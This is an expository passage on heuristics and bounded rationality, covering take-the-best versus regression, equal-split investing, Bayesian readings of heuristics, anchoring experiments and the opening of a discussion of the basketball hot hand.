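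The simple rule and the full calculation tied on accuracy, but the task was easy enough that a version of the rule that took the cues in random order still scored 64.7%. Much of the accuracy came from recognition. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else can use recognition on about half the pairs and be right 80% of the time. Guessing on the rest brings the overall score to 65%. After hearing of every city, the same person would fall to 50%, because recognition would no longer separate any pair. Two other linear models scored only about 62%, but the whole gap disappeared when the researchers made them favour recognised cities too.

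The contest also tested how well the methods fit known data, not how well they predicted new cases. Regression calculated its weights from the true populations of all 83 cities and was then tested on those same cities. This is the kind of test where regression ought to be at its strongest.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this in 1999 by using 20 real data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. One task was to identify which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to one half of the data and tested it on the other half. The averages over the 20 data sets were as follows.

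| Method | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on known data, but it lost nine points on new data, while the others lost four each. This left take-the-best three points ahead of regression. The margin was small, but Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently put take-the-best 5 to 10 points behind regression.

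In 2003, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger, more modern methods than regression: a neural network, two methods that classify a new case by its resemblance to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. On the German cities, take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods learned from no more than 40% of the cities, but did worse when they learned from more. However, the tests included the cities the methods had learned from, which rewards memorising. In 2006, Brighton repeated the comparison and tested the methods only on new cities. Take-the-best beat every other method at every sample size, and he found similar results in most of 20 data sets.

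Take-the-best seems to gain its advantage by ignoring the overlap between cues. For example, a city with a top football team is also likely to be on the main railway line, so the second fact adds less once one knows the first. A more careful version of take-the-best allows for this by recalculating the validity of the remaining cues after each choice, using only the pairs still undecided. Mathematicians have proved that this version fits known data better, but on new cities it did worse than the plain version and about as badly as the tree-building programs. Each recalculation uses fewer pairs, so the order of the later cues depends increasingly on chance. The plain version avoids this problem because it does not recalculate.

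### Splitting money equally

A more extreme rule, from investment, uses no data. Someone choosing among *N* investments puts 1/*N* of the money in each. The standard alternative, which won Harry Markowitz a Nobel prize, uses past returns to estimate how much each investment earns and how they move together, then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Markowitz split his money equally when he saved for his own retirement.

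In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared splitting money equally across assets with 14 optimising methods on seven sets of financial data. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return or the amount of trading required. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by how much the return varies. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the risky one.

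An earlier draft, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), *1/N*, shows how much worse the optimisers do on new data. For sectors of the American stock market, the Markowitz mix had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when the researchers calculated the mix from the same months they scored it on, against 0.19 for the equal split. When the optimiser had to use past months to choose a mix for the next one, its ratio fell to 0.08. For a set of international stock indexes, it fell from 0.21 to −0.07, against 0.13 for the equal split.

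The reason is that the calculation magnifies small estimation errors. DeMiguel and colleagues imagine two assets that each return 8% a year, carry the same risk and move almost in step. The right mix is half and half. If an investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money into it and takes a short position of 535% in the other. Investors usually estimate from 60 or 120 months of returns, but the basic optimiser would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50.

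Some optimisers ranked above the equal split on the Sharpe ratio, though mostly by margins that could be chance. These methods tried only to reduce risk and did not allow bets against any asset. They were also simplified, since they ignored past returns, the least reliable part of the data. DeMiguel and colleagues stress that they used the equal split as a yardstick and did not mean to recommend it. They say optimising should beat it when the record is long, the assets are few, and the best mix is much better than an equal one.

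Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no method beat the equal split on every data set and measure, but more methods than in the original study beat it on some. The basic optimiser's results were erratic. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.06 against 0.22 for the equal split on a set of American industries, but 0.42 against 0.19 on a set of 24 American stock portfolios. They attribute the additional successes to more volatile markets in recent decades. This fits poorly with Gigerenzer and Brighton's expectation that noisier data favour simple rules, though volatile markets may differ from calm ones in more than noise.

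### When simple rules lose

Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue for ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment in which someone uses it. They therefore do not claim that simple rules are better in general. Their view is more than a truism only if one can identify in advance the environments that suit a heuristic, and they have worked out some of the conditions that make an environment suitable.

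How well take-the-best does depends partly on how steeply the importance of the cues falls. Suppose a weighted sum gives four cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Adding everything up then always leads to the same choice that take-the-best reaches with one cue. If the weights were 4, 3, 3 and 3, stopping at the first cue would often lead to a different answer. Cues that largely repeat one another also favour take-the-best, since the ones it skips add little. Early studies found that tallying did well when the outcome was hard to predict, when the cues overlapped and when there were at most ten cases per cue.

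Knowing that a rule suits the structure of an environment is not enough to know that it will predict well from a limited sample. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues were unrelated and their validities fell steeply. Take-the-best has no bias there, yet the more careful version that recalculates validities predicted better. In another environment, where every cue pointed the right way but some separated the options more often than others, take-the-best predicted better. Both results came almost entirely from how much each version's predictions varied from sample to sample, rather than from bias.

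The broadest comparison suggests that simple rules perform well, but no better than full calculation. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets from fields such as medicine, sport and ecology, each with 13 to 601 objects. They trained every method on half the objects and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.7% |
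| Decision trees | 74.6% |
| Take-the-best | 74.3% |
| One cue for every decision | 73.4% |
| Tallying | 72.5% |

Logistic regression, a version of regression designed for either-or outcomes, beat take-the-best by less than half a point, and even the method that used the same single cue every time came within 1.3 points. So the evidence that simple rules lose little accuracy is stronger than the evidence that they gain any. When the methods had only a handful of comparisons to learn from, the order changed, and tallying was generally the most accurate.

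Şimşek and Buckmann's algebra shows why so few examples are enough. To use a cue, a learner has to know which way it points. If a cue is right 80% of the time, a learner who has seen one example has an 80% chance of having inferred the right direction, and will judge the next pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. After three examples the figure is 74%, and the maximum for this cue is 80%. Ranking two cues is harder. After one example, a learner has only a 55% chance of placing an 80% cue above a 70% one, but ranking them wrongly reduces accuracy only slightly because the two cues are nearly as good as each other.

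### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, accept that simple rules can beat regression but dispute the explanation. In Bayesian inference, the stronger the prior (the expectation held before seeing the data), the less the data can change it. Ordinary regression has in effect no prior, so its estimates depend entirely on the sample, even when the sample is small. Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying and take-the-best are at the opposite extreme, equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors.

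For tallying, the proof starts from a method called ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

squared prediction error + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights)

With *θ* at zero this is ordinary regression. Raising *θ* pulls all the weights towards zero, which has the same effect as a stronger prior belief that the weights are small. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that the person already knows which way each cue points. As the prior becomes infinitely strong, the weights shrink towards zero and also become equal to one another. A choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so the result is the same as counting the cues for each side. Take-the-best comes from a different prior, which assumes that the cues do not overlap. At infinite strength, this prior makes the person judge each cue in isolation, as ranking by validity does. Going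 by the single strongest cue then gives the same choices as take-the-best.

Some methods fall between the extremes, using all the evidence but discounting it. Parpart and colleagues tested them on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. A prior of intermediate strength performed best on every data set, whatever the size of the training sample. They conclude that discarding information is never best if it can be combined with the right prior. Gigerenzer and Brighton had written that "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" where less-is-more effects hold, even if thinking took no effort. That may be true when the alternative is regression, but not when it is a well-chosen intermediate method.

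The commuter example shows why. After 11 timed journeys, the fixed guess and the average are about equally good, each with a squared error of about 9. An estimate halfway between them has half the bias of the fixed guess, which contributes 2.25 to the squared error, and a quarter of the variance of the average, which contributes 2.27. Its total squared error is about 4.5, half that of either method alone.

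The argument assumes that the blend's weights are roughly right for the amount of data, and a blend is better only when they are. In the same example, the halfway estimate has an error of about 27 after one journey, three times that of the fixed guess, and 2.5 after a hundred, when the plain average has an error of 1. Parpart and colleagues could identify the best strength because they had tested every strength on new cases. A person deciding between two schools has no such results, and must either know the right strength from experience or estimate it from the same scarce data. Somebody who can do neither may be better off with a crude rule than with a badly tuned blend.

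Another of their results weakens the case for tallying. When they gave every method the correct direction of each cue, ordinary regression beat tallying. Some of regression's earlier defeats must therefore have come from small samples in which it got the direction of a cue wrong, for instance by treating a top football team as a sign of a small town, a mistake people seldom need data to avoid. On the other hand, the results from one of the old data sets were what defenders of heuristics would expect. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than regression after 20 training cases and worse after 100.

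Statisticians can also combine simple rules with regression. *Robust priors for regularized regression* describes a method that first fits tallying or take-the-best, then pulls the regression weights towards the heuristic's answer instead of towards zero. The heuristic serves as a sensible starting point from which the data can move the estimate.

### Whether people use these rules, and when

Computer contests compare rules with each other and need no human participants. Gigerenzer and Goldstein openly assumed that people use take-the-best and asked how accurate such people would be. Choices that agree with the rule are weak evidence that people use it, because a person who adds up all the information may choose the same way, as with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1. Parpart and colleagues also suggest that heuristics may fit human choices well only because they mimic a subtler strategy that uses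 all the information.

The evidence is strongest for recognition. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report experiments in which the rule of choosing the recognised city predicted 90 to 100 percent of each participant's choices, even after participants had learned facts that pointed the other way. This is good evidence that people use recognition, but it is less clear that they use it well, since a flexible reasoner would sometimes abandon it when given better information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also report that American students did slightly better on the populations of German cities, about which they knew little, than on those of American cities, while German students did slightly better on American cities.

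Recent work still treats whether people use these rules as an open question. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum as baseline theories of how people choose, and aims to automate the search for better ones. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) also starts its search from take-the-best and tallying. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) is closer to Parpart and colleagues because it explains human learning and decisions by priors suited to the environment.

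If people do have a collection of simple rules, they also need a way of choosing among them. Gigerenzer and Brighton concede that nobody fully understands how this happens, but argue that what people remember narrows the choice. A visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who had heard of Andy Roddick but not of Tommy Robredo could rely on recognition, and little else, to predict the winner of a match between them. Recognition predicted the matches of 2003 and 2005 at least as accurately as the official rankings and the seedings. A visitor who knew both players would need some other rule. There is also some evidence that people switch rules sensibly. On unfamiliar problems, where people cannot yet know which cue is best, a substantial proportion wait until two cues favour the same option, and this rule works well when people know little about how valid the cues are.

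Choosing between take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum is harder, because the right choice depends on how many cases a person has seen and how much the cues overlap. Someone who picks the rule that has worked best so far is again estimating from a small sample, and may pick one that did well by luck. Researchers avoid this problem when they report which rule won a contest, because they have already seen the new data. Long experience may help. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe retail managers who classify customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than an elaborate statistical model.

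Savers are a less encouraging example for the adaptive view. In their 2006 draft, DeMiguel and colleagues cite studies of people who divide their contributions evenly among the funds they use, a habit that weakens as the number of funds grows. Their own analysis found that an equal split has the greatest advantage over optimising when there are many assets, because each additional asset adds more quantities to estimate. People therefore seem to split their money most evenly where the rule helps least. This may do them little harm, since few savers have a long enough record of returns for optimising to do better than an equal split even with a handful of funds, but it is not what one would expect of people who fit their rules to their circumstances.

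## Anchoring in the laboratory

Simple rules like take-the-best save people the trouble of gathering information. Anchoring may save them time, because slightly adjusting a number already in mind is faster than working out an estimate from nothing. Whether the time saved is worthwhile depends on how people get from the first number to the final estimate, and psychologists have long disagreed about this.

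Most of their experiments use the same two questions as the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Participants first judge whether some quantity, such as the length of a river, is larger or smaller than a given number, and then estimate it.

### Stopping too soon or remembering selectively

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, and the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later proposed why people might stop adjusting too soon. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that, on this account, people check whether the number in mind is plausible, adjust it if it is not, and repeat until they reach a plausible value. For example, many Americans asked to guess the boiling point of water on Mount Everest start from 100 °C (212 °F) and work downwards because they know the air is thinner there. Someone who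 finds anything between 65 and 85 °C plausible would stop at about 85 °C, but would stop at about 65 °C if they had started from 20 °C and worked upwards.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed in the late 1990s. In their view, the first question makes people consider whether the quantity might be about as large as the anchor and search their memory for facts that fit. Those facts are still fresh when people make their estimate. Someone asked whether the Danube is longer than 5,000 km may think of all the countries it crosses, while someone asked about 500 km may think of how close Vienna is to Budapest.

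The two explanations lead to different predictions about effort. If people stop adjusting too soon, paying them to be accurate should make them adjust further. If they are working from a one-sided set of facts, more effort need not help. For years the evidence seemed to favour selective accessibility, because payment did little to reduce the effect of anchors that experimenters supplied. Payment did help when people had produced the starting number themselves, as with the boiling point, and Epley and Gilovich concluded that the two kinds of anchor work through different mechanisms. In 2010 Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found that payment increased adjustment from both kinds of anchor, as long as people knew which way to adjust.

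Selective accessibility has since lost ground. Röseler and colleagues consider it falsified by experiments from 2019 and 2021. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, also found that its results fitted selective accessibility less well than adjustment. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards.)

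But the adjustment account has also had trouble with replication. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat work from Epley and Gilovich's 2006 paper *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*. One failed. The other had mixed results, in that people anchored, but a warning, a second task to occupy the mind, and a taste for hard thinking did not affect how strongly they did so. The metastudy, however, found that occupying people's minds increased anchoring, so the evidence on mental load is divided.

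### A model in which every step costs time

Neither of the older accounts specifies how much adjustment would be sensible. Falk Lieder and three colleagues (2017) tried to calculate this in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, using a method from statistics for exploring complicated probabilities by taking many small random steps.

In their model, a person starts from the anchor and considers a small random change, up or down. If the new number seems more likely to be right than the current one, the person adopts it. If it seems less likely, the person adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods, so a number that seems half as likely as the current one is adopted half the time. Sometimes accepting less likely numbers in this way means that, after enough steps, the person will land on each number as often as they believe it to be right,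 wherever they started.

Each step takes time, and the gains shrink. On average, a roughly constant share of the remaining error survives each step. Writing *r* for that share and *t* for the number of steps, the average estimate is approximately

*rᵗ* × anchor + (1 − *rᵗ*) × true value

The factor 1 − *rᵗ* is the relative adjustment, the share of the distance from the anchor to the true value that the person has covered. A resource-rational person chooses the *t* that minimises expected error plus a penalty for the steps.

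In this example, the anchor is off by 10 and each step halves the error. The table shows the remaining error plus the penalty for the steps taken.

| Steps | Error left | Total if a step costs 1 | Total if a step costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | **8** |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | **4.25** | 10.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 4.63 | 12.63 |

When each step carries a penalty of 1, it is best to stop after three steps, with an error of 1.25, because a fourth would reduce the error by only about 0.6. When the penalty is 3, it is best to stop after one step, with an error of 5. In both cases the remaining error is towards the anchor, so someone who measured only accuracy would see a bias.

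The best number of steps depends on the penalty for error as well as the penalty for time. If each step adds a time penalty of 3 and the penalty per unit of error doubles, the totals for zero to three steps become 20, 13, 11 and 11.5, so two steps are best. Doubling both penalties leaves the best number of steps unchanged, because only their ratio matters.

People can't choose the ideal number of steps for each question, because they would need to know the answer to see how far off the anchor was. Lieder and colleagues therefore assume that people settle beforehand on a number of steps that works well across the questions they usually meet. People would then cover the same share of the distance whether the anchor is near or far, so the bias would grow in proportion to the distance. Under Epley and Gilovich's rule, by contrast, people stop at the first plausible value, so they will reach 85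 °C whether they start at 100 °C or 200 °C. The evidence falls somewhere between these predictions. Anchoring grows with distance at first, but raising an absurdly high anchor adds less than raising a realistic one by the same amount.

Lieder and colleagues do not claim that the brain runs this procedure. Many other step-by-step methods have the same diminishing returns and would lead to the same broad predictions. That makes the theory more plausible, but it also means that an experiment confirming the predictions does not favour random steps over the alternatives.

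### Predicting when a bus will leave

The same team tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Most anchoring experiments ask about facts such as river lengths, so researchers cannot tell how much of an error comes from the anchor and how much from ignorance. Lieder and colleagues controlled what participants knew by asking them about invented commuters. Participants saw a bus timetable and ten examples of when the bus had actually left. They then learned when a commuter had reached the stop, and they predicted his departure time by clicking on a timeline.

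Every participant did this under four sets of rules. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points. In two conditions participants lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in two they lost 30 points for each second they took, which used up all 100 points after 3.3 seconds. No condition had a deadline. The stakes were small, with 100 points worth one cent in the first experiment.

The first experiment supplied no anchor, so the researchers inferred people's starting point from how their predictions varied with the true departure times. Half the trials used a punctual bus and a commuter who arrived early, to draw that starting point towards a low number. The researchers recruited 30 people online and kept 24, after excluding six who misunderstood the timeline or the costs.

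In the second experiment, Lieder and colleagues supplied a number by asking, before each prediction, whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. That time was three minutes past the scheduled departure of either the first bus or the second. They recruited 60 people and kept 43, excluding one for incomplete data and 16 for misunderstanding the task. They call this rate of misunderstanding high for a laboratory but not unusual for long online experiments.

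The relative adjustments, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

| What costs points | First experiment (no number supplied) | Second experiment (number supplied) |
|---|---|---|
| Only errors | 57.8% ± 4.8 | 44.4% ± 8.4 |
| Neither | 43.6% ± 11.2 | 30.0% ± 7.4 |
| Both | 42.5% ± 9.8 | 32.0% ± 9.1 |
| Only time | 19.6% ± 9.0 | 24.5% ± 6.5 |

People adjusted furthest from the anchor when they lost points only for errors, and least when they lost points only for time. In both experiments, they adjusted by nearly the same amount when they lost points for both as when they lost points for neither, as the model predicts. The paper reports in its text that penalizing errors raised adjustment from 31.2% to 34.2% in the second experiment, but its averages for the four conditions imply a rise from 27.3% to 38.2%.

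These results are good evidence that people think more when the penalty for thinking longer is low and the penalty for mistakes is high. They are weaker evidence that people do this by adjusting from an anchor, partly because nobody could have known exactly when the bus would leave. If a bus is five minutes late on average, with random variation and no other information available, the best prediction is always five minutes. That prediction does not change with the actual departure times, so it would look like a complete failure to adjust even though no anchor was involved. Some of the apparent shortfall in the table must come from this unpredictability. The buses were equally unpredictable on average in all four conditions, so unpredictability cannot explain the differences between them, but carelessness might. People who lose nothing by a mistake may click near the middle of the line without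 thinking, which would also make their predictions follow the true times less closely.

The second experiment can test whether people started from the supplied number, because that number is known. In the paper's example, the buses are 20 minutes apart, so the two anchors would be too. If people had started from the supplied number and covered less than a third of the distance, their predictions should still have differed by about 14 minutes. The average predictions were 10.0 minutes after a low anchor and 12.1 after a high one, a gap of about two minutes. The researchers estimated that people started at 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, which are only 3 minutes apart. The supplied number clearly affected the predictions, but most people seem to have started somewhere else.

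Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two levels of each cost, so they cannot tell whether people adjust their effort gradually, as the model requires, or switch between a fast way of answering and a slow one.

### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

The basic anchoring effect has held up well. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Management Science*, combines 2,601 results, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. It estimates the average effect at *g* = 0.825, meaning that the group averages differ by 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates followed a bell curve, about 80% of the people who saw a high number would give a higher estimate than the average person who saw a low one. The effect stays large after corrections for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

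Results vary widely around this average, and about 94% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects are smaller or absent when people see a number only in passing, when the number measures something different from the estimate, and when the number is random.

Attempts to repeat individual experiments follow the same pattern. A 2014 study, *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, reported that numbers in the surroundings changed what consumers would pay. David Shanks and colleagues tried to repeat it in 2020 and found no reliable effect, although the usual two-question procedure produced strong anchoring in the same project. They suggest that a number acts as an anchor only if people explicitly think about it. An earlier paper, *Subliminal anchoring*, claimed that numbers shown too briefly to notice could act as anchors, but two large preregistered replications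 found no sign of this.

Explicit attention to an anchor does not always produce an anchoring effect when people spend real money. In *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (2025), Li, Weigel and colleagues repeated a field experiment on anchoring and framing in which residents bid for products that manage water runoff. The original experiment found that an anchor raised bids by 31%. The replication estimated an increase of 3.4%, with a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%, which excludes the original estimate and includes zero.

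Li and colleagues blame low statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. They estimate that anchoring studies like this one routinely have less than 30% power, and that the original design had 46%. When power is below 50%, an estimate equal to the true effect falls short of the usual threshold for significance, so any positive result that reaches it must overstate the effect. The replication raised power to 96%.

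Other field evidence is stronger. Some of the same researchers ran a randomised trial on bids for conservation contracts. Ferraro, Messer and colleagues report that final bids were 46% higher on average when the starting value was 100%. But a bidder who does nothing keeps the preset starting value, so part of the 46% may come from inertia. That would make the trial a poor guide to how a number alone affects judgment.

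Warning people about anchoring does not eliminate it either. In *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, Weber and Röseler (2025) explained anchoring to 78 people and asked them not to let the numbers influence them. High anchors still produced higher estimates than low ones on 14 of 17 questions, though the experiment could not reliably measure which individuals were more prone to anchoring.

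### Time limits that made no difference

If people adjust step by step, giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. In the halving example, a person who would normally take three steps but has time for only one ends with an error of 5 instead of 1.25. Röseler and colleagues tested this prediction in four preregistered studies with a total of 898 participants.

| Task | People | Time allowed | Did estimates move towards the anchor? | Did less time strengthen the pull? |
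|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the lengths of rivers | 180 | Two minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes | No |
| Marking distances between cities on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, they moved too far away from it | No |
| Choosing between two counts of the letter b | 60 | One second, or no limit | No | No |
| Classic questions, such as the top speed of a house cat | 368 | Seven seconds, or no limit | Yes | No |

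Across the four studies combined, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). Only two of the studies are very informative, because the other two found no anchoring effect for a time limit to strengthen. In the city study, participants could respond only in the last two seconds of each trial, whatever its length, and Röseler and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have felt the same pressure throughout. The letter study reached 60 of its planned 100 participants.

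The river study and the classic questions are harder to discount. In the river study, high anchors produced estimates about 1,500 km longer than low anchors did without a time limit, and about 1,630 km longer under time pressure. The difference between these figures could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. On the classic questions, people without a time limit took 9.9 seconds on average and people with one took 4.2, but the extra time did not visibly reduce anchoring.

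Röseler and colleagues conclude that the idea of adjustment in a single direction should be abandoned, and they suggest a model in which people move back and forth. This challenges Lieder's model less than the title of their paper might suggest, because Lieder's model doesn't require people to know which way to adjust, and its steps run in both directions. On average, people still move towards their belief, since they accept steps towards more plausible numbers more often.

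The missing effect of time is a more serious problem. In the random-step model, as in the older one, fewer steps mean more anchoring, regardless of direction. The model could still be right if people finish adjusting within a few seconds, before limits of four or seven seconds can interrupt them. Lieder's participants had reason to answer within about three seconds when they lost points for taking longer. Röseler and colleagues concede that no experiment can rule out very fast adjustment, but they doubt it because people can describe their steps when asked, which seems hard to do for a process that lasts a fraction of a second.

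A time limit might also have made people think faster without making them stop earlier. That would reconcile the result with the model, but a theory about the value of time should predict whether people will think faster or stop earlier, and this one does not.

Röseler and colleagues object that the bus task is so unlike ordinary anchoring experiments that its results may not be about anchoring. The small gap between the predictions after low and high anchors lends this objection some support. The experiments also differed in design. Lieder and colleagues penalized time and errors and let people decide how long to think, whereas Röseler and colleagues set time limits and paid nothing for accuracy. People who have no reason to be accurate may take few steps however much time they have, in which case a time limit would make no difference. An experiment that used the classic questions, paid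 for accuracy, and varied both the penalty for time and the time limit would be a fairer test than either team has yet run.

### Why anyone would use a random number

The wheel of fortune experiment is hard to reconcile with the view that anchoring is rational, because participants watched the wheel spin and had reason to think its number was arbitrary. In the random-step model, the starting number need not be related to the answer, since enough steps will remove its influence. With too few steps, some of that influence remains. The model can therefore explain how a random number affects an estimate, but not why a person would start from that number instead of their own rough guess.

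In the halving example with a step cost of 1, starting from a random number that is off by 10 leads to a total cost of 4.25. Starting from a private guess that is off by 4 leads to a total cost of 3 (one step, leaving an error of 2). The random number is therefore the better start only if coming up with a guess adds more than 1.25 to the total, slightly more than the cost of one step. It might for a question about the United Nations, on which a person may have no guess ready, but it almost certainly would not for the height of a woman or the price of a car.

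A bad starting number does only modest harm, though. From a number that is off by 40, the best plan takes five steps, and the steps plus the remaining error total 6.25, only 2 more than from a number four times closer. Someone who habitually takes three steps would end up with an error of 5 and a total of 8. So a habit of starting from whatever number is in mind would add only a little to the total in most cases, even where it is not the best policy.

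Lieder and colleagues offer another reply, based on research into conversation. People normally try to say things that are relevant. If a friend asks whether a flat costs more or less than £400,000, the friend probably has a reason for mentioning that figure, so a listener who knows little about property does well to treat it as a clue. Participants may treat an experimenter's figure the same way. Lieder and colleagues suggest this as one reason why people adjusted less in the second bus experiment than in the first.

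Many experiments supply informative numbers, whether or not participants see them that way. Weber and Röseler obtained their anchors by multiplying or dividing the true value by 1.8, which gave 5,332 and 1,646 metres for the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain at 2,962 metres. Röseler and colleagues used twice or half the true length of each river and told participants whether the right answer was higher or lower. Someone with no idea of a river's length would have been wise to stay near the number. Anchoring on such questions may be sensible, so asking people to ignore the anchor is a strange test of their rationality.

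The hint explanation predicts that anchoring should weaken when people have reason to think a number is uninformative, and it generally does. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds weaker or no effects for random numbers, and the metastudy found that less informative anchors had weaker effects. The metastudy is the better evidence here because it varied the anchors experimentally, whereas a meta-analysis compares studies that may differ in many other ways. The effect that random numbers sometimes still have remains unexplained. If it comes from a habit that people learned in conversation and still follow in the laboratory, it is a mistake, even if the habit is useful elsewhere.

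Defenders of anchoring sometimes argue both that the anchor is a useful hint and that people stop adjusting early to save time and effort. These explanations compete, because someone who treats a number as evidence and moves their estimate towards it is doing what a Bayesian with unlimited time would do. The more of the effect the hint explains, the less is left for saving effort to explain. On present evidence, both seem to play a part. Informative anchors have a stronger effect, as the hint explanation predicts, and the metastudy found more anchoring when people were mentally busy, which fits the effort explanation. How much each contributes is unknown.

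### A cost that nobody can see

The resource-rational model has one quantity that researchers cannot observe, the cost of a step of thought. In the halving example, a step cost of 1 leads to a relative adjustment of 87.5% and a step cost of 3 leads to 50%. If the cost is high enough, the person never moves from the anchor, and if it is low enough, they adjust almost all the way. Some step cost would therefore make the model roughly match any single measurement of anchoring. A critic can fairly say that the size of a bias, taken alone, does not support the claim that people are using their time well.

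The bus experiments show how much the model depends on the hidden burden of thinking. Errors lost points and taking longer carried no penalty, so a person who cared only about points should have kept adjusting until there was nothing left to gain. Participants covered 58% of the distance in the first experiment and 44% in the second. The unpredictability of the buses may account for part of the shortfall. The model can explain the rest only if thinking is unpleasant or keeps people from something they would rather do. That is surely true, but nobody measured how large the effect was.

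Changes in the amount of adjustment are a better test than the amount itself. Whatever the hidden penalty is, a larger penalty for error should never reduce adjustment, and a larger penalty for time should never increase it. The bus experiments could have contradicted these predictions, but their results matched both. Results from other tasks are less consistent with the predictions. The metastudy found that payment for accuracy made little or no difference, while *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker anchoring in studies that offered it. Tversky and Kahneman's payments had no effect on anchoring in the wheel experiment.

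The model can account for these failures. A person with only a vague idea of the right number finds a step in the wrong direction nearly as plausible as a step in the right one, so each additional step gains very little and paying for accuracy produces little adjustment. This would also fit Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson's finding that payment works when people know which way to go. The explanation is reasonable, but it depends on a second factor that researchers rarely measure, how sure each participant was. If payment works, defenders of the model can say that people knew enough to benefit, and if it fails, that they did not, or that the payment was too small to outweigh the effort.

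Researchers could limit this freedom by estimating from one task how much accuracy a person will give up to save effort, then using that estimate, unchanged, to predict how strongly the same person will anchor on another. They would also have to ask beforehand how certain people were of each answer. Lieder and colleagues partly addressed the problem by comparing how well their model and its rivals, including Epley and Gilovich's, fit the bus data, and theirs fit best. The comparison shows that their model describes those choices well, but not that people valued the effort they saved more than the accuracy they gave up, because the only measure of that effort's value is the choices the model is meant to explain.

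## Seeing patterns that are not there

The tendency to see patterns is easier to test than anchoring, because researchers can check whether a pattern exists and what a person gains or loses by expecting it. They cannot directly measure the effort that anchoring saves. Defenders argue that expecting patterns is a good policy because real ones are so common outside casinos and laboratories. Most of the research concerns streaks, and some streaks that psychologists long dismissed as imaginary now look real.

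### The hot hand in basketball

Many basketball players, coaches and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky asked 100 fans about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans put his chance of success at 61% after a made shot and 42% after a miss.

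The main test was a shooting experiment with 26 players from Cornell University's teams. Most took 100 shots from a distance where the researchers expected them to make about half, and they changed position after every shot. They made 49% of the shots that followed three or more makes in a row and 45% of those that followed three or more misses. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. Gilovich and his co-authors found no hot hand in professional games either, and concluded that the belief was a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that people expect random sequences to alternate more than they do, and so see a hot hand in an ordinary run of luck.

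Players and coaches never accepted this, but for about 30 years most researchers did.

### Three flips of a coin

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, found a mistake in the test. The mistake is easiest to see with a fair coin. Suppose someone flips the coin three times and, whenever it lands heads, writes down the result of the next flip. There are eight equally likely sequences.

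| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | none |
| TTH | none | none |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

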